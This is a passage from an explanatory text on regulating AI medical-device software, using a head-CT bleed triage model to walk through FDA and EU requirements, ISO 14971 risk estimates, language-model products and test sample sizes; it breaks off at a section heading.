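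Many teams start from a model that someone else trained on public images rather than from random parameters. That model is also SOUP, though no one publishes defect lists for parameters. The FDA asks which dataset the original developers used and how the company obtained the model. The dataset matters because leakage can occur if, for example, the same public collection of head scans was used to pretrain the model and to build the company's test set.

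### Freezing and converting the model

The team stops training and freezes the parameters, the threshold and the image preparation before the final test begins. The FDA wants the company to report any difference between the tested and released versions and assess its effect, so that the agency can rule out adjustments made after somebody saw the test results.

A trained model rarely goes into the product unchanged. Engineers convert it to a format that runs fast on a hospital server, and often store its parameters with fewer digits. They may also rewrite the image preparation code in another programming language. Each change can shift the scores slightly. Most scans keep the same result, but a scan with a score of 0.421 and a threshold of 0.42 can lose its flag.

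The company can run 2,000 scans through both the original and the converted model and compare the results scan by scan. It sets the limits beforehand, for instance that no score changes by more than 0.01 and no more than two scans cross the decision threshold. The comparison should start from the files as the scanner sends them, so that it includes the image preparation. A faulty conversion can turn the brain image upside down and still produce a plausible score for every scan.

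The final test then runs the converted model on the hardware that the instructions specify. The same set-up shows whether the software meets its three-minute limit when forty scans arrive at once, and whether it returns an error or silently skips scans when the graphics processor runs out of memory.

### Building on another company's language model

A large language model is a trained model that produces text. Only a few firms can afford to build the strongest ones, so a medical company that wants to use one normally rents access or downloads a published model. General-purpose models like these, which others adapt to their own tasks, are also called foundation models. If the maker of the bleed software used a rented language model in a second product that drafts the radiologist's report, almost every step described above would become harder.

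The company cannot give a full account of the training data because the model's developer seldom publishes one, so it cannot rule out that test data was included in training. The model may have memorized public example reports, so the company needs to test the product on material that has never been online. There is also no defect list in the sense of IEC 62304.

Any vendor-hosted model is hard to justify in a medical device because the vendor can change the version without notice. A contract for a fixed, dated version helps until the vendor retires that version, and the company must then verify the product again on the vendor's schedule. The product can also send the same few hundred test requests every night and raise an alarm if the answers change. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers controls the version, but the training data remain unknown.

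Adapting a model adds items to the software configuration. A company may retrain the model on its own reports, connect it to a database, or only write a prompt with detailed instructions that go with each request. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classifies such methods by features that include mechanism, goal, data needs and persistence, and links these to the documentation that the MDR requires. This classification helps a manufacturer explain how it adapted the model. A prompt should have the same control as code, since one added sentence can change every report.

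A language model's output is also harder to test. The bleed model can give only two answers, so a tester can count the wrong ones, but a language model can describe one scan in many acceptable and many wrong ways, and may word its answer differently each time. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which expressly sets no policy. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the risks the agency names include invented content, unclear limits of the intended use, little insight into third-party models and declining performance.

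MedTech Dive reported that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, and is considering an approach modelled on how physicians qualify. The product would first pass standard tests of knowledge and safety. The company would then confirm the results clinically, for example on real patient records or by running the software unseen alongside normal care. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a lawyers' blog on FDA matters, objects that this amounts to verification and validation under new names. Her better point is that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, and the paper does not discuss how to write design inputs for a product whose answers vary. R-61 to R-64 fill this gap for the bleed model, but nobody has yet shown how to fill it for free text.

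The FDA also suggested "foundation model device master files", which could give the agency information about a model that the device maker did not build. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any device use, and that the device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness on its own. If the file stayed confidential between the developer and the FDA, it would help the reviewer more than the manufacturer, whose SOUP records would still have the same gaps. Katten, a law firm, adds that manufacturers may have to monitor both the underlying model and their own after the sale. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year.

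### Language-model products that have passed review

The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. According to McGuireWoods (2026), the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and described it as the first for software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app does not mention a language model. It classes UpDoc with drug dose calculators, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators.

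The design made this possible. A clinician enters the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rule and the target range, and the software computes the dose from these settings. By default it changes a dose by no more than 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical help. The law firm Steptoe describes the dosing logic as a locked-down algorithm, with the language model handling only the conversation. Later changes that the FDA has approved in advance must also keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Separating an unpredictable component from reviewable code in this way is an advantage under IEC 62304.

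Separating the dose code from the conversation software does not remove the risk of a wrong dose. If a patient says "one forty" and the conversation software records 240, the dose code will calculate correctly from a wrong number. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) also places the main danger in the conversation. The FDA's decision summary reports human factors studies and software testing but gives no error rate for the conversation, and the manufacturer did no clinical testing for the submission. The public record does not identify the language model, its version or the prompts. When the manufacturer made its announcement, Innolitics was not sure that the announcement referred to the December clearance.

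In Europe, a notified body has certified Prof. Valmed as a class IIb medical device. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, its language model searches a database of validated medical sources and answers health professionals with references. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, calls it the first clearance of its kind anywhere. The product generates free text, and its safeguards are a closed set of sources and trained readers who can check the references. The second safeguard works only if busy doctors do check them.

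Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* announces a class IIa certificate for software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. The company's coding assistant, which suggests diagnosis and procedure codes, reached the same class in February 2026. Nothing enters the patient's record until the clinician approves it. Tandem argues that the note belongs in class IIa because later treatment decisions rely on it. The announcement does not name the underlying model.

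In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth product that uses a foundation model to detect and locate suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). It outputs marked findings, which a company can test much as it would test the bleed model. Software that drafts the report is at an earlier regulatory stage. Aidoc's First Read, for chest X-rays, received a breakthrough designation from the FDA in June 2026, and Harrison.ai announced one for its own report-drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

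## Managing the risks of a model that is sometimes wrong

A model that meets all its requirements will still miss some bleeds and raise some false alarms. Before selling it, the company has to work out whom those errors could hurt, how badly and how often, and what it can do about them. ISO 14971 is the standard for this work. As with ISO 13485, the European Commission has listed its European version under the MDR.

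### From hazard to harm

The current edition of ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation exists when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

ISO's companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, illustrates the chain with a 220-volt wire inside a device. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) reproduces the text.) The wire's insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), the user switches the device on (0.1) and then opens the cover (0.1). Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻⁵ for P1, the probability of the hazardous situation. This multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. P2, the probability that the situation then injures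 someone, is 0.001 for death, so the probability of a death is P1 × P2 = 10⁻⁸.

ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Management has to write a policy on this, and the risk management plan contains criteria based on that policy, often as a grid of severity against probability. The guidance gives an example probability scale from "improbable", below one in a million, to "frequent", at one in a thousand or more.

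If a risk is too high, the company considers control measures in a fixed order of priority. The guidance uses a ventilator whose software might fail and push too much air into the patient:

1. Make the design itself safe, with a blower that cannot produce high pressure.
2. Add a protective measure, such as an over-pressure valve.
3. Give information for safety, such as an instruction to use only the manufacturer's breathing hose.

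The company checks that each risk-control measure is in the product, that it works, and that it creates no new risk. If the remaining, or residual, risk is still unacceptable and cannot practicably be reduced further, the company may weigh it against the medical benefit, but not against cost savings. Finally, it judges all the residual risks together. The MDR is stricter. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so a company selling in Europe cannot stop reducing a risk just because it has reached an acceptable level.

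### One year at one hospital

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 head CT scans a year and 5% of them show a bleed. On the tuning data, the model has a sensitivity of 95% (the share of bleeds it flags) and a specificity of 94% (the share of scans without bleeding that it leaves unflagged). At these rates, it flags 475 of the 500 bleeds and misses 25. It also flags 570 of the 9,500 scans without bleeding, so about 45% of its 1,045 alarms are right.

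The 45% share of correct alarms depends on how common bleeds are at the hospital as well as on the model. At a hospital where one scan in ten shows a bleed, about 64% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

A specificity of 94% also fails requirement R-62, which allows flags on at most 5% of scans without bleeding. The company could raise the threshold until the model complies. If that lowers sensitivity by one point, the hospital will have 95 fewer false alarms a year but miss five more bleeds. The 570 false alarms a year come to one or two a day, so the clinicians on the team may well prefer to catch the five bleeds. The company can then relax R-62 to 6% if it records the reason and approves the change before the final test.

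The radiologist still reads every scan, but that does not make the errors harmless.

| Result | Scans a year | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed | 25 | Flagged scans overtake it, or the radiologist sees no flag and looks less carefully |
| False alarm | 570 | It delays other patients, interrupts the radiologist and weakens trust in the next alarm |
| Correct alarm | 475 | It delays other patients, some of whom have a different emergency |

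A false alarm can also mislead the radiologist. Some stroke patients have a blocked artery and need a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors generally withhold if they see bleeding. If the flag leads a tired radiologist to mistake a harmless calcium deposit for blood, the patient may not get the drug.

### Estimating the harm

The clinical figures below are illustrative, and a real company would have to justify each one. The guidance suggests that device experts estimate P1 and medical experts estimate P2.

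If flagged scans overtake one in five of the 25 missed bleeds, five patients a year are delayed, and P1 for this delay is 5 in 10,000. If a delay within the ten-minute limit seriously harms one in a hundred of these patients, the probability of serious harm is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per scan, which is "remote" on the example scale. Without the limit, a two-hour delay might seriously harm twelve in a hundred, and the probability would be twelve times as high.

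At one hospital, a "remote" probability of serious harm means one seriously harmed patient in twenty years, but at 200 hospitals it means ten a year. The guidance allows a company to calculate probability per use, per device or across a population, and a company that expects to grow should consider more than one of these measures.

Misplaced trust in the software may do more harm than delay. Suppose that radiologists working alone would overlook 2% of the 25 bleeds, which tend to be faint, but would overlook 10% when the software has raised no flag. Two more patients a year would then go undiagnosed. If one in ten of them were seriously harmed, that would be 0.2 patients a year, four times the harm from delay, and the ten-minute limit would not prevent it.

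If 100 of the 475 correctly flagged patients would otherwise have waited an extra hour, and the wait would have seriously harmed six of them, flagging would prevent six serious harms a year, far more than 0.25. But this result depends heavily on the 100, because emergency doctors already phone the radiologist about their sickest patients. A company that assumes all 475 benefit is overstating its case.

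### Assumed failure and measured error

When a company sets the safety class of its software, IEC 62304 requires it to assume that the software fails, which seems to contradict these calculations. ISO/TR 24971 explains why software faults need separate treatment. They are systematic, meaning that a certain combination of inputs triggers a given fault every time, and the fault otherwise stays hidden. No agreed method exists for estimating how often such faults occur, so the guidance has companies evaluate these risks by severity alone.

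The 25 missed bleeds are different, because the company has measured their rate and the model is working as specified. An annex to the guidance, written for laboratory tests, treats false negatives and false positives as hazards of normal use and an unavoidable part of the residual risk. The annex applies to CT software only by analogy, but the analogy is close, since a blood test with a cut-off value also gives a yes-or-no result that is sometimes wrong.

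The company can therefore reconcile the two approaches by keeping separate entries in its risk file:

- **Faults.** A faulty conversion turns the image upside down. Nobody can estimate the probability, so severity alone decides how much prevention and testing the company needs.
- **Measured errors.** The model misses a bleed on an ordinary scan. The company enters a rate, preferably the worst one its requirements permit. R-61 allows a sensitivity of 92%, which would mean 40 missed bleeds a year, not 25.
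- **Errors with an unknown rate.** The model misses a bleed in a patient with metal clips, and the test set contains only three such patients. The overall 95% says almost nothing about them. The August 2025 draft of ISO's guidance on machine learning, ISO's *Medical devices*, also falls back on severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability.

If a company has too few scans to measure an error, it can collect more or exclude the affected patients from the product's intended purpose. A good test score does not lower the software's safety class, because the class also has to cover faults that the test did not trigger.

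### Limits on inputs

Limiting the inputs is usually the most dependable control, since it does not rely on anyone's attention. The import step can reject scans of children, scans with contrast agent and scans from unlisted scanners. Metal clips may be harder to detect automatically, and the company has to test that check like any other.

When the import rejects a scan, that patient is not prioritised. If it rejects 4% of scans, about 20 of the 400 rejected each year will show bleeds, nearly as many as the model misses. The display must mark these scans "not assessed", because a blank space would look the same as a negative result.

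### The radiologist as a safeguard

Makers of diagnostic software often rely on human review as their main control. The August 2025 draft lists human oversight with a way to intervene among protective measures, the second level of priority. But the annex on laboratory tests counts a check that the manufacturer only recommends to the user as information for safety, the lowest level. For the bleed software, an instruction that "radiologists must read every scan" is information for safety. A worklist that prevents anyone from closing a scan without opening it is a protective measure, although it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the scan carefully.

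Evidence from other uses of AI suggests that people do not check its output reliably. In a 2023 experiment published in the journal Radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%. Wrong suggestions therefore misled even experienced readers, though the effect may be smaller in a hospital, since the readers knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

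Clinicians who use AI may also lose skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before the introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital whose triage software goes down for a day may be worse off than one that never had it. The August 2025 draft suggests instructions for monitoring and maintaining users' skills, but a software company can hardly enforce them.

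Neither study tested triage software. The bleed software would mislead a radiologist by failing to flag a scan that contains a bleed. Of the 8,955 unflagged scans, 25 contain bleeds, or about one in 358. A radiologist who reads 30 unflagged scans a week would encounter a missed bleed about once every three months and have little reason to doubt the software in between.

### Displaying confidence, and warnings

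Some designers want to show the model's score so that users can judge how far to trust it. A score of 0.60 can be read as a 60% chance of bleeding only if the company has checked that about 60% of scans with that score show a bleed, and that share varies between hospitals with how common bleeds are. A high score on a false alarm could also make the radiologist more likely to believe it. In the US, displaying a score may take the product outside the triage device type, as a red outline would.

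Warnings are the last resort in ISO 14971, and the company has to verify that they work. A warning is useful only if it tells the user what to do. "Read unflagged scans with the same care as flagged ones" gives a radiologist an instruction, while "The software may be inaccurate" does not. The company must separately disclose significant residual risks, for example that the model misses about one bleed in twenty and that most of the bleeds it misses are small.

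According to the guidance, too many warnings make each one less effective, and instructions can conflict. Its example is X-ray staff who are told never to leave an unconscious patient unattended and also to stand behind a protective screen. A radiologist told to "read flagged scans at once" and to "finish each scan without interruption" would face the same kind of conflict.

### Usability engineering under IEC 62366-1

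Under IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, the company describes the users, the place and the task, identifies the parts of the interface that affect safety, lists the hazards of use, and then tests the finished interface with users, which is called the summative evaluation.

For the bleed software, the company could give fifteen radiologists a simulated worklist with false alarms, a scan marked "not assessed" and one unflagged bleed. If four of them take "not assessed" to mean "normal", the label needs to change. The test is much weaker at detecting misplaced trust in the software. Even if each radiologist had a one in ten chance of overlooking the bleed because of the missing flag, there would be a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that none of them did. The radiologists will probably also be more careful than usual because they know they are being watched.

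IEC 62366-1 does not cover deliberate misuse, such as when a radiologist understands the instructions but still skims unflagged scans at the end of a long shift. Changes to the interface cannot fully control this behaviour. ISO 14971 does cover it when it is reasonably foreseeable, and the company may need other measures. For instance, it could agree with hospitals that a second radiologist rereads a random sample of unflagged scans every month.

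### ISO/TS 24971-2 and its American and British predecessor

In June 2026 ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, its first guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Much of it goes back to work by AAMI and BSI. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that the two bodies called for such guidance in a 2020 white paper. AAMI issued a consensus report in 2022, which the FDA recognised, according to AAMI (2023). The next year AAMI turned it into the technical report TIR 34971, and BSI published the same text as a British standard. Barbella (2023) reported that the two organisations planned to propose it to ISO as an international standard. The draft that ISO (2026) put to a vote in February 2026 credits TIR 34971 with valuable input.

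The new document follows the clauses of ISO 14971 in order and adds no requirements. It also has four annexes:

- Annex A explains bias, which the drafts define as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain people, groups or objects.
- Annex B lists examples of hazards with the events that lead to harm and possible control measures.
- Annex C contains questions that help a team find the characteristics of its product that affect safety.
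- Annex D deals with autonomy, on a scale from level 0 (manual support) to level 5 (full autonomy with continuous learning).

NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes Annex B as the most valuable part. The annex's 15 rows cover problems such as poor data, overfitting and excessive trust, and the maker of the bleed software can compare them with its own risk file. The section on work after the sale calls for retraining triggers and criteria for returning to an older version.

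NSF mainly criticizes the guidance for naming the risks but rarely helping a company measure them. The guidance mentions sample sizes, the reliability of labels and limits for declining performance without going into detail. Some of its advice also suits other products better than the bleed model. The August 2025 draft suggests looking for bias by changing the age, race or gender in a patient's record and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. This is easy with written records, but the bleed model takes only an image as input, so the company would have to compare the model's results across groups of real patients instead.

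### Products that use language models

ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. This exclusion was added to the scope late, between the August 2025 and February 2026 drafts. It is understandable because, according to NSF, the guidance assumes a model with a limited set of outputs and a correct answer to compare them with.

NSF calls the exclusion "leaky" because language models are machine-learning models under the document's definitions. A company that uses a language model only to sort reports into "urgent" and "not urgent", or that builds an image classifier on a foundation model, has to decide whether the exclusion applies to its product and justify that decision in the risk file.

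ISO 14971 still applies to an excluded product, as it does to every medical device, and ISO/TR 24971 provides general guidance. TIR 34971 is also useful because it covers machine learning in general and has no such exclusion, although it dates from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894, the general standard on AI risk, is a poor substitute because it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which could include a missed sales target. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is useful for identifying hazards, such as invented content, but does not provide methods.

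A company whose software drafts radiology reports would have to list its own hazards: the draft mentions a bleed that is not there, leaves one out, or puts one on the wrong side of the head. Radiologists could then check 2,000 drafts against the scans and count each type of error, which gives a starting point for P1. The company would have to repeat the count whenever the model or the prompt changes.

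## Showing that the product works

The risk estimates for the bleed software assume a sensitivity of 95%, which the company measured on its tuning data. It chose the threshold using those same scans, so the figure probably overstates the model's sensitivity. Reviewers want results from scans that were not used in development, and they check whether those results support what the company claims the software does for patients.

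### Three kinds of evidence in Europe

The MDR requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and judges clinical data on its device for as long as the device is on the market. The MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the evidence for software into three parts.

| Part | What the company has to show | For the bleed software |
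|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The output corresponds to a real medical condition | Radiologists have long known that fresh blood looks bright on CT; a literature review is enough |
| Technical performance | The software reliably produces the right output from its input | Tests of the import, the timing and the accuracy on stored scans |
| Clinical performance | The intended users get clinically relevant results for the intended patients | Sensitivity and specificity in the target population; radiologists who understand the flags |

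The clinical association is usually easy to show, but it is not established for every claim. One of the MDCG's examples is an app that measures sleep and also predicts whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. Doctors accept that poor sleep affects health, but nobody has established that sleep quality predicts whether the treatment will succeed, so the manufacturer needs its own study to support that claim.

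The MDCG expects evidence for each claimed benefit separately. If the maker of the bleed software claims that patients recover better, it has to show better recovery. A claim that radiologists read urgent scans sooner is much easier to support, and it counts as a clinical benefit under the MDR, whose definition includes a positive effect on patient management.

It is less clear whether the company may rely on stored scans. The MDCG says a prospective study, which follows patients from the start, may be necessary if the software's output affects decisions about their care, and moving a scan up the queue is arguably such a decision. But the MDCG's closest example is software that finds aneurysms, spinal fractures and liver cysts on CT scans. For that software, it considers a usability assessment sufficient alongside the other two parts, and suggests a prospective study only where stored data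 do not cover the variety of scans. A reasonable plan for the bleed software is to test accuracy on stored scans and run a short study of waiting times at one or two hospitals. If the notified body puts the product in class III, the company will probably need a clinical investigation anyway.

### Testing the software alone, or radiologists with and without it

In the US, the type of product largely determines the type of study. The federal rule on triage software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires proof that the triage is effective. It also requires the algorithm's accuracy, with confidence intervals and separate results by lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment. A company can measure accuracy without any radiologist using the product, and RAPS's textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* confirms that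 reviewers evaluate triage devices mainly with such stand-alone tests.

If software points to a place in the image, its maker must instead show that clinicians read better with it. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to run a reader study to test this, and expressly excludes triage software. So a developer that adds the red outline around the suspected bleed will probably need a reader study as well as a new predicate.

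A typical reader study might have twelve radiologists and 200 scans. In the first session, each radiologist reads half the scans with the software and half without it. At least four weeks later, to give them time to forget the images, they read the same scans the other way round. That makes 4,800 readings. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. Radiologists differ, so the analysis has to allow for the choice of readers as well as the choice of scans, and adding a thousand scans to a study with only three readers does little to reduce the uncertainty in its results.

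Such a study is still artificial. The FDA warns that radiologists may read differently when they know that no patient depends on the result. It also warns about studies in which each radiologist reads a scan alone and then immediately again with the software. Radiologists who know that help is coming may put less effort into the unaided reading, which makes the software look more useful than it is.

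Stand-alone tests avoid these problems by leaving the radiologist out, so they cannot detect misplaced trust in the product, which may be its largest risk. They can measure how quickly the software sends an alert, but this reveals little about waiting times, because a fast alert helps the patient only if somebody then opens the scan. For example, Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke*, a summary of a stroke and bleed triage product, reports that the software sent its alerts within 58 to 151 seconds, against a limit of three and a half minutes.

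### How many bleeds the test needs

A test on a limited number of scans gives an estimate, and the usual way to express its uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If the company repeated the test many times on fresh scans, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true value. For an expected sensitivity p and an interval of plus or minus d, the number of bleeds is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 73

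Scans without a bleed do not count here, because sensitivity concerns only the patients who have one.

The formula gives a symmetrical interval, which fits poorly near 100%. Suppose the model flags 69 of 73 bleeds, or 94.5%. The exact interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, runs from 86.6% to 98.5%. The lower end, which is the one that matters for patients, is about eight points below the estimate.

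With 73 bleeds the company can describe its model but can hardly show that it beats a limit. To claim a sensitivity above 90%, it needs the whole interval to lie above 90%. If the true sensitivity is 95% and the company wants an 80% chance of success, the formula is:

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the limit of 0.90, p₁ is the expected 0.95, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance. The numerator is about 0.595 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 240. If 5% of head scans show a bleed, the company has to collect about 4,800 consecutive scans, which would take nearly half a year at a hospital that does 10,000 a year.

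Exact methods require somewhat more bleeds. With 239 bleeds, an exact test allows at most 14 misses, and a model with a true sensitivity of 95% has a 78% chance of passing. With 244 bleeds, the test allows 15, and the chance rises to about 83%.

The number of bleeds needed depends heavily on the gap between the required sensitivity and the model's true sensitivity. Requirement R-61 sets the limit at 92%, and showing with the same confidence that the model meets it takes about 570 bleeds, or 11,400 consecutive scans. If the model's true sensitivity were 93%, it would take about 5,600 bleeds, which no small company will collect. The team should decide early whether R-61 applies to the measured score or to the lower end of the confidence interval, because after the test everyone will prefer the lenient reading.

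Companies with similar products set a lower threshold. For NeuroICH, which also looks for bleeding on head CT, the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 80%, according to a summary from Innolitics. The result was 94.8% (89.7% to 97.4%). Innolitics' *JLK-ICH* gives 80% as the pass mark for the sensitivity and specificity of another such product. If the true sensitivity is 95%, about 40 bleeds are enough to show that it exceeds 80%. The FDA has also cleared a product whose maker reports a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% (AuntMinnie's *mlHealth 360 secures FDA 510(k) for ICH triage tool*). At a hospital with 500 bleeds a year, a sensitivity of 87% means 65 misses, compared with 25 at 95%. Claiming more than 90% is therefore a commercial and clinical choice, not a requirement for the US market.

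### Results by scanner, age group and hospital

A test with enough bleeds overall may still have too few in the subgroups for which the FDA wants separate results. Suppose the model flags 228 of 240 bleeds, and the company splits the result by scanner maker:

| Scanner maker | Bleeds | Flagged | Sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 144 | 96.0% | 91.5% to 98.5% |
| B | 70 | 65 | 92.9% | 84.1% to 97.6% |
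| C | 20 | 19 | 95.0% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| All | 240 | 228 | 95.0% | 91.4% to 97.4% |

The model's result on maker C's scanners looks fine, with 95% of bleeds found, but the model might really miss a quarter of the bleeds on those scanners and have reached 95% by luck. The company can collect more scans from maker C's scanners or leave those scanners out of the instructions for use.

Under the FDA's guidance, a company needs a statistically convincing result for a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. To claim more than 90% for each of the three scanner makers, with the usual correction for testing three claims at once, the company needs about 326 bleeds per maker, or 978 in total, which takes about 19,600 consecutive scans. Age groups add further sample-size requirements, and a combination such as patients over 80 on maker C's scanners will nearly always be too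 small to assess.

The results also need a separate analysis for each hospital, because the overall average can hide a weak one. If the software flags 228 of 240 bleeds, those could be 176 of 180 (98%) at three hospitals and 52 of 60 (87%) at a fourth. Scans from one hospital resemble each other because they share scanners, settings and a patient population, so 240 bleeds from four hospitals contain less information than 240 from forty. To compensate, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of bleeds per hospital and ρ measures how alike they are. With 60 bleeds per hospital and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.59, so a study that would otherwise need 240 bleeds needs about 380.

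Companies have chosen test sites in opposite ways. Innolitics reports that CuraRad-ICH was tested on 388 scans from 296 facilities, which gives a good picture of the country but too few scans to assess any single hospital. Harrison-AI tested its triage product at only five hospital networks (Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise*), with enough scans to compare them with each other. The second design is more informative for a product that is most likely to fail because of an unfamiliar scanner or local practice, provided the hospitals differ and none of them supplied training data.

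### Enriched samples

Few companies wait for 4,800 consecutive scans. Most enrich the sample, collecting a higher share of scans with bleeds than a hospital would see. The maker of the bleed software could use 240 scans with bleeds and about 540 without, for a total of about 780. The 540 scans without bleeds are enough to measure a specificity of 94% to within two points.

Enrichment doesn't change sensitivity and specificity if the company selects cases fairly within each group, but it raises the share of alarms that are correct. In the CuraRad-ICH test, 213 of the 388 scans showed a bleed. The reported sensitivity was 90.6% and the specificity 93.1%, so about 94% of the alarms in the test were correct. At a hospital where 5% of scans show a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 41% of alarms correct, so a sales brochure that quotes the 94% is misleading even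 though the figure is accurate for the test.

A fair sample of bleeds is hard to collect. If the 240 bleeds come from a trauma ward, most will be large and obvious. If the company finds them by searching old radiology reports for the word "haemorrhage", it leaves out every bleed that the original radiologist overlooked, and a second look would have mattered most for those patients. In another bleed triage test, the company collected its scans "consecutively", according to Innolitics, yet about two thirds showed a bleed. No ordinary hospital has that proportion, so the company presumably took consecutive positive scans and consecutive negative scans separately. This method is sound, but the company should state it in the file.

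The FDA also allows a "stress test", which enriches the sample with difficult cases such as very small bleeds. This allows a smaller reader study, but it can exaggerate the benefit if the software helps most with those cases. The agency advises against choosing cases by how well the software does on them. Enrichment also affects readers, since radiologists who notice that every second scan shows a bleed will look harder.

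### When the reference standard is wrong

The neuroradiologists who label the scans make mistakes, and in a consecutive sample a few mistakes can badly distort the result. In the sample of 4,800 scans, 240 have bleeds and 4,560 don't. If the experts wrongly mark just 1% of the clean scans as bleeds, that adds 46 false bleeds. The model correctly leaves nearly all of these unflagged, and each unflagged scan counts as a miss, so its measured sensitivity falls from 95% to about 81%. In the enriched sample of 780 scans, the same error rate adds only five or six false bleeds, and measured sensitivity is about 93%.

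If experts recheck only the scans on which they and the model disagree, the model's score rises, because nobody rechecks the scans on which both made the same mistake. A company that wants a second review should also include a random sample of the scans on which the experts and the model agreed.

The FDA wants the analysis to allow for disagreement among the experts where appropriate. It also expects the experts who set the reference standard not to be the radiologists in the reader study. Sometimes there is better evidence than expert opinion, such as a follow-up scan. A bleed changes over days, so a second scan can often settle whether a faint bright spot was blood or calcium. But only some patients get one, usually those whose doctors were worried, so a test that includes only them doesn't represent ordinary patients.

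### Using a test set twice

Good test scans are expensive, and the company will want to use them again for the next version of its model. Each use tells the developers something about the test scans, so the FDA discourages reuse after retraining. It accepts reuse if the company keeps the scans away from the developers, logs every use and follows some further rules:

- The company draws each test set at random from a larger collection that keeps growing.
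- It sets a small limit on how often any scan may be used, and retires scans from outdated equipment.
- Each new reader study has new readers.

The company also reports the results for reused and new scans separately. Suppose version 2 of the bleed model flags 96% of 120 reused bleeds and 91% of 120 new ones. The five-point gap suggests the model has adapted to the reused scans, but it could also be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about three points. The company should therefore report both figures and rely on the one from the new scans.

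### Standards for these tests are still drafts

IEC 62304 contains no method for measuring a trained model, and two IEC projects are meant to fill this gap. One of them, IEC 63450, adds tests for AI components to the ordinary software tests. According to IEC's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, it covers models that stay fixed and models that learn under the manufacturer's control, with an annex for models that keep learning in use. The draft has reached the stage where national committees vote on it. The German public could comment until 24 September 2026, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

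IEC 63521 sets out a process for evaluating performance, and BSI's *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Device* describes it in terms that match the MDCG's three parts. The standard is further behind in development. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 22 August 2025, according to *Machine learning-enabled medical device*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), and a draft for voting still has to follow.

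In April 2026 the responsible committee expected the first publications from its AI projects in 2026 (IEC, 2026). The most likely candidate may be IEC 63524, a narrower standard on test methods for lung-image software, whose vote closed in December 2025 (IEC, *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). None of the three will be ready in time for the first release of the bleed software. The company can still use the drafts as checklists, but it cannot declare conformity to them.

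### What evidence marketed products have

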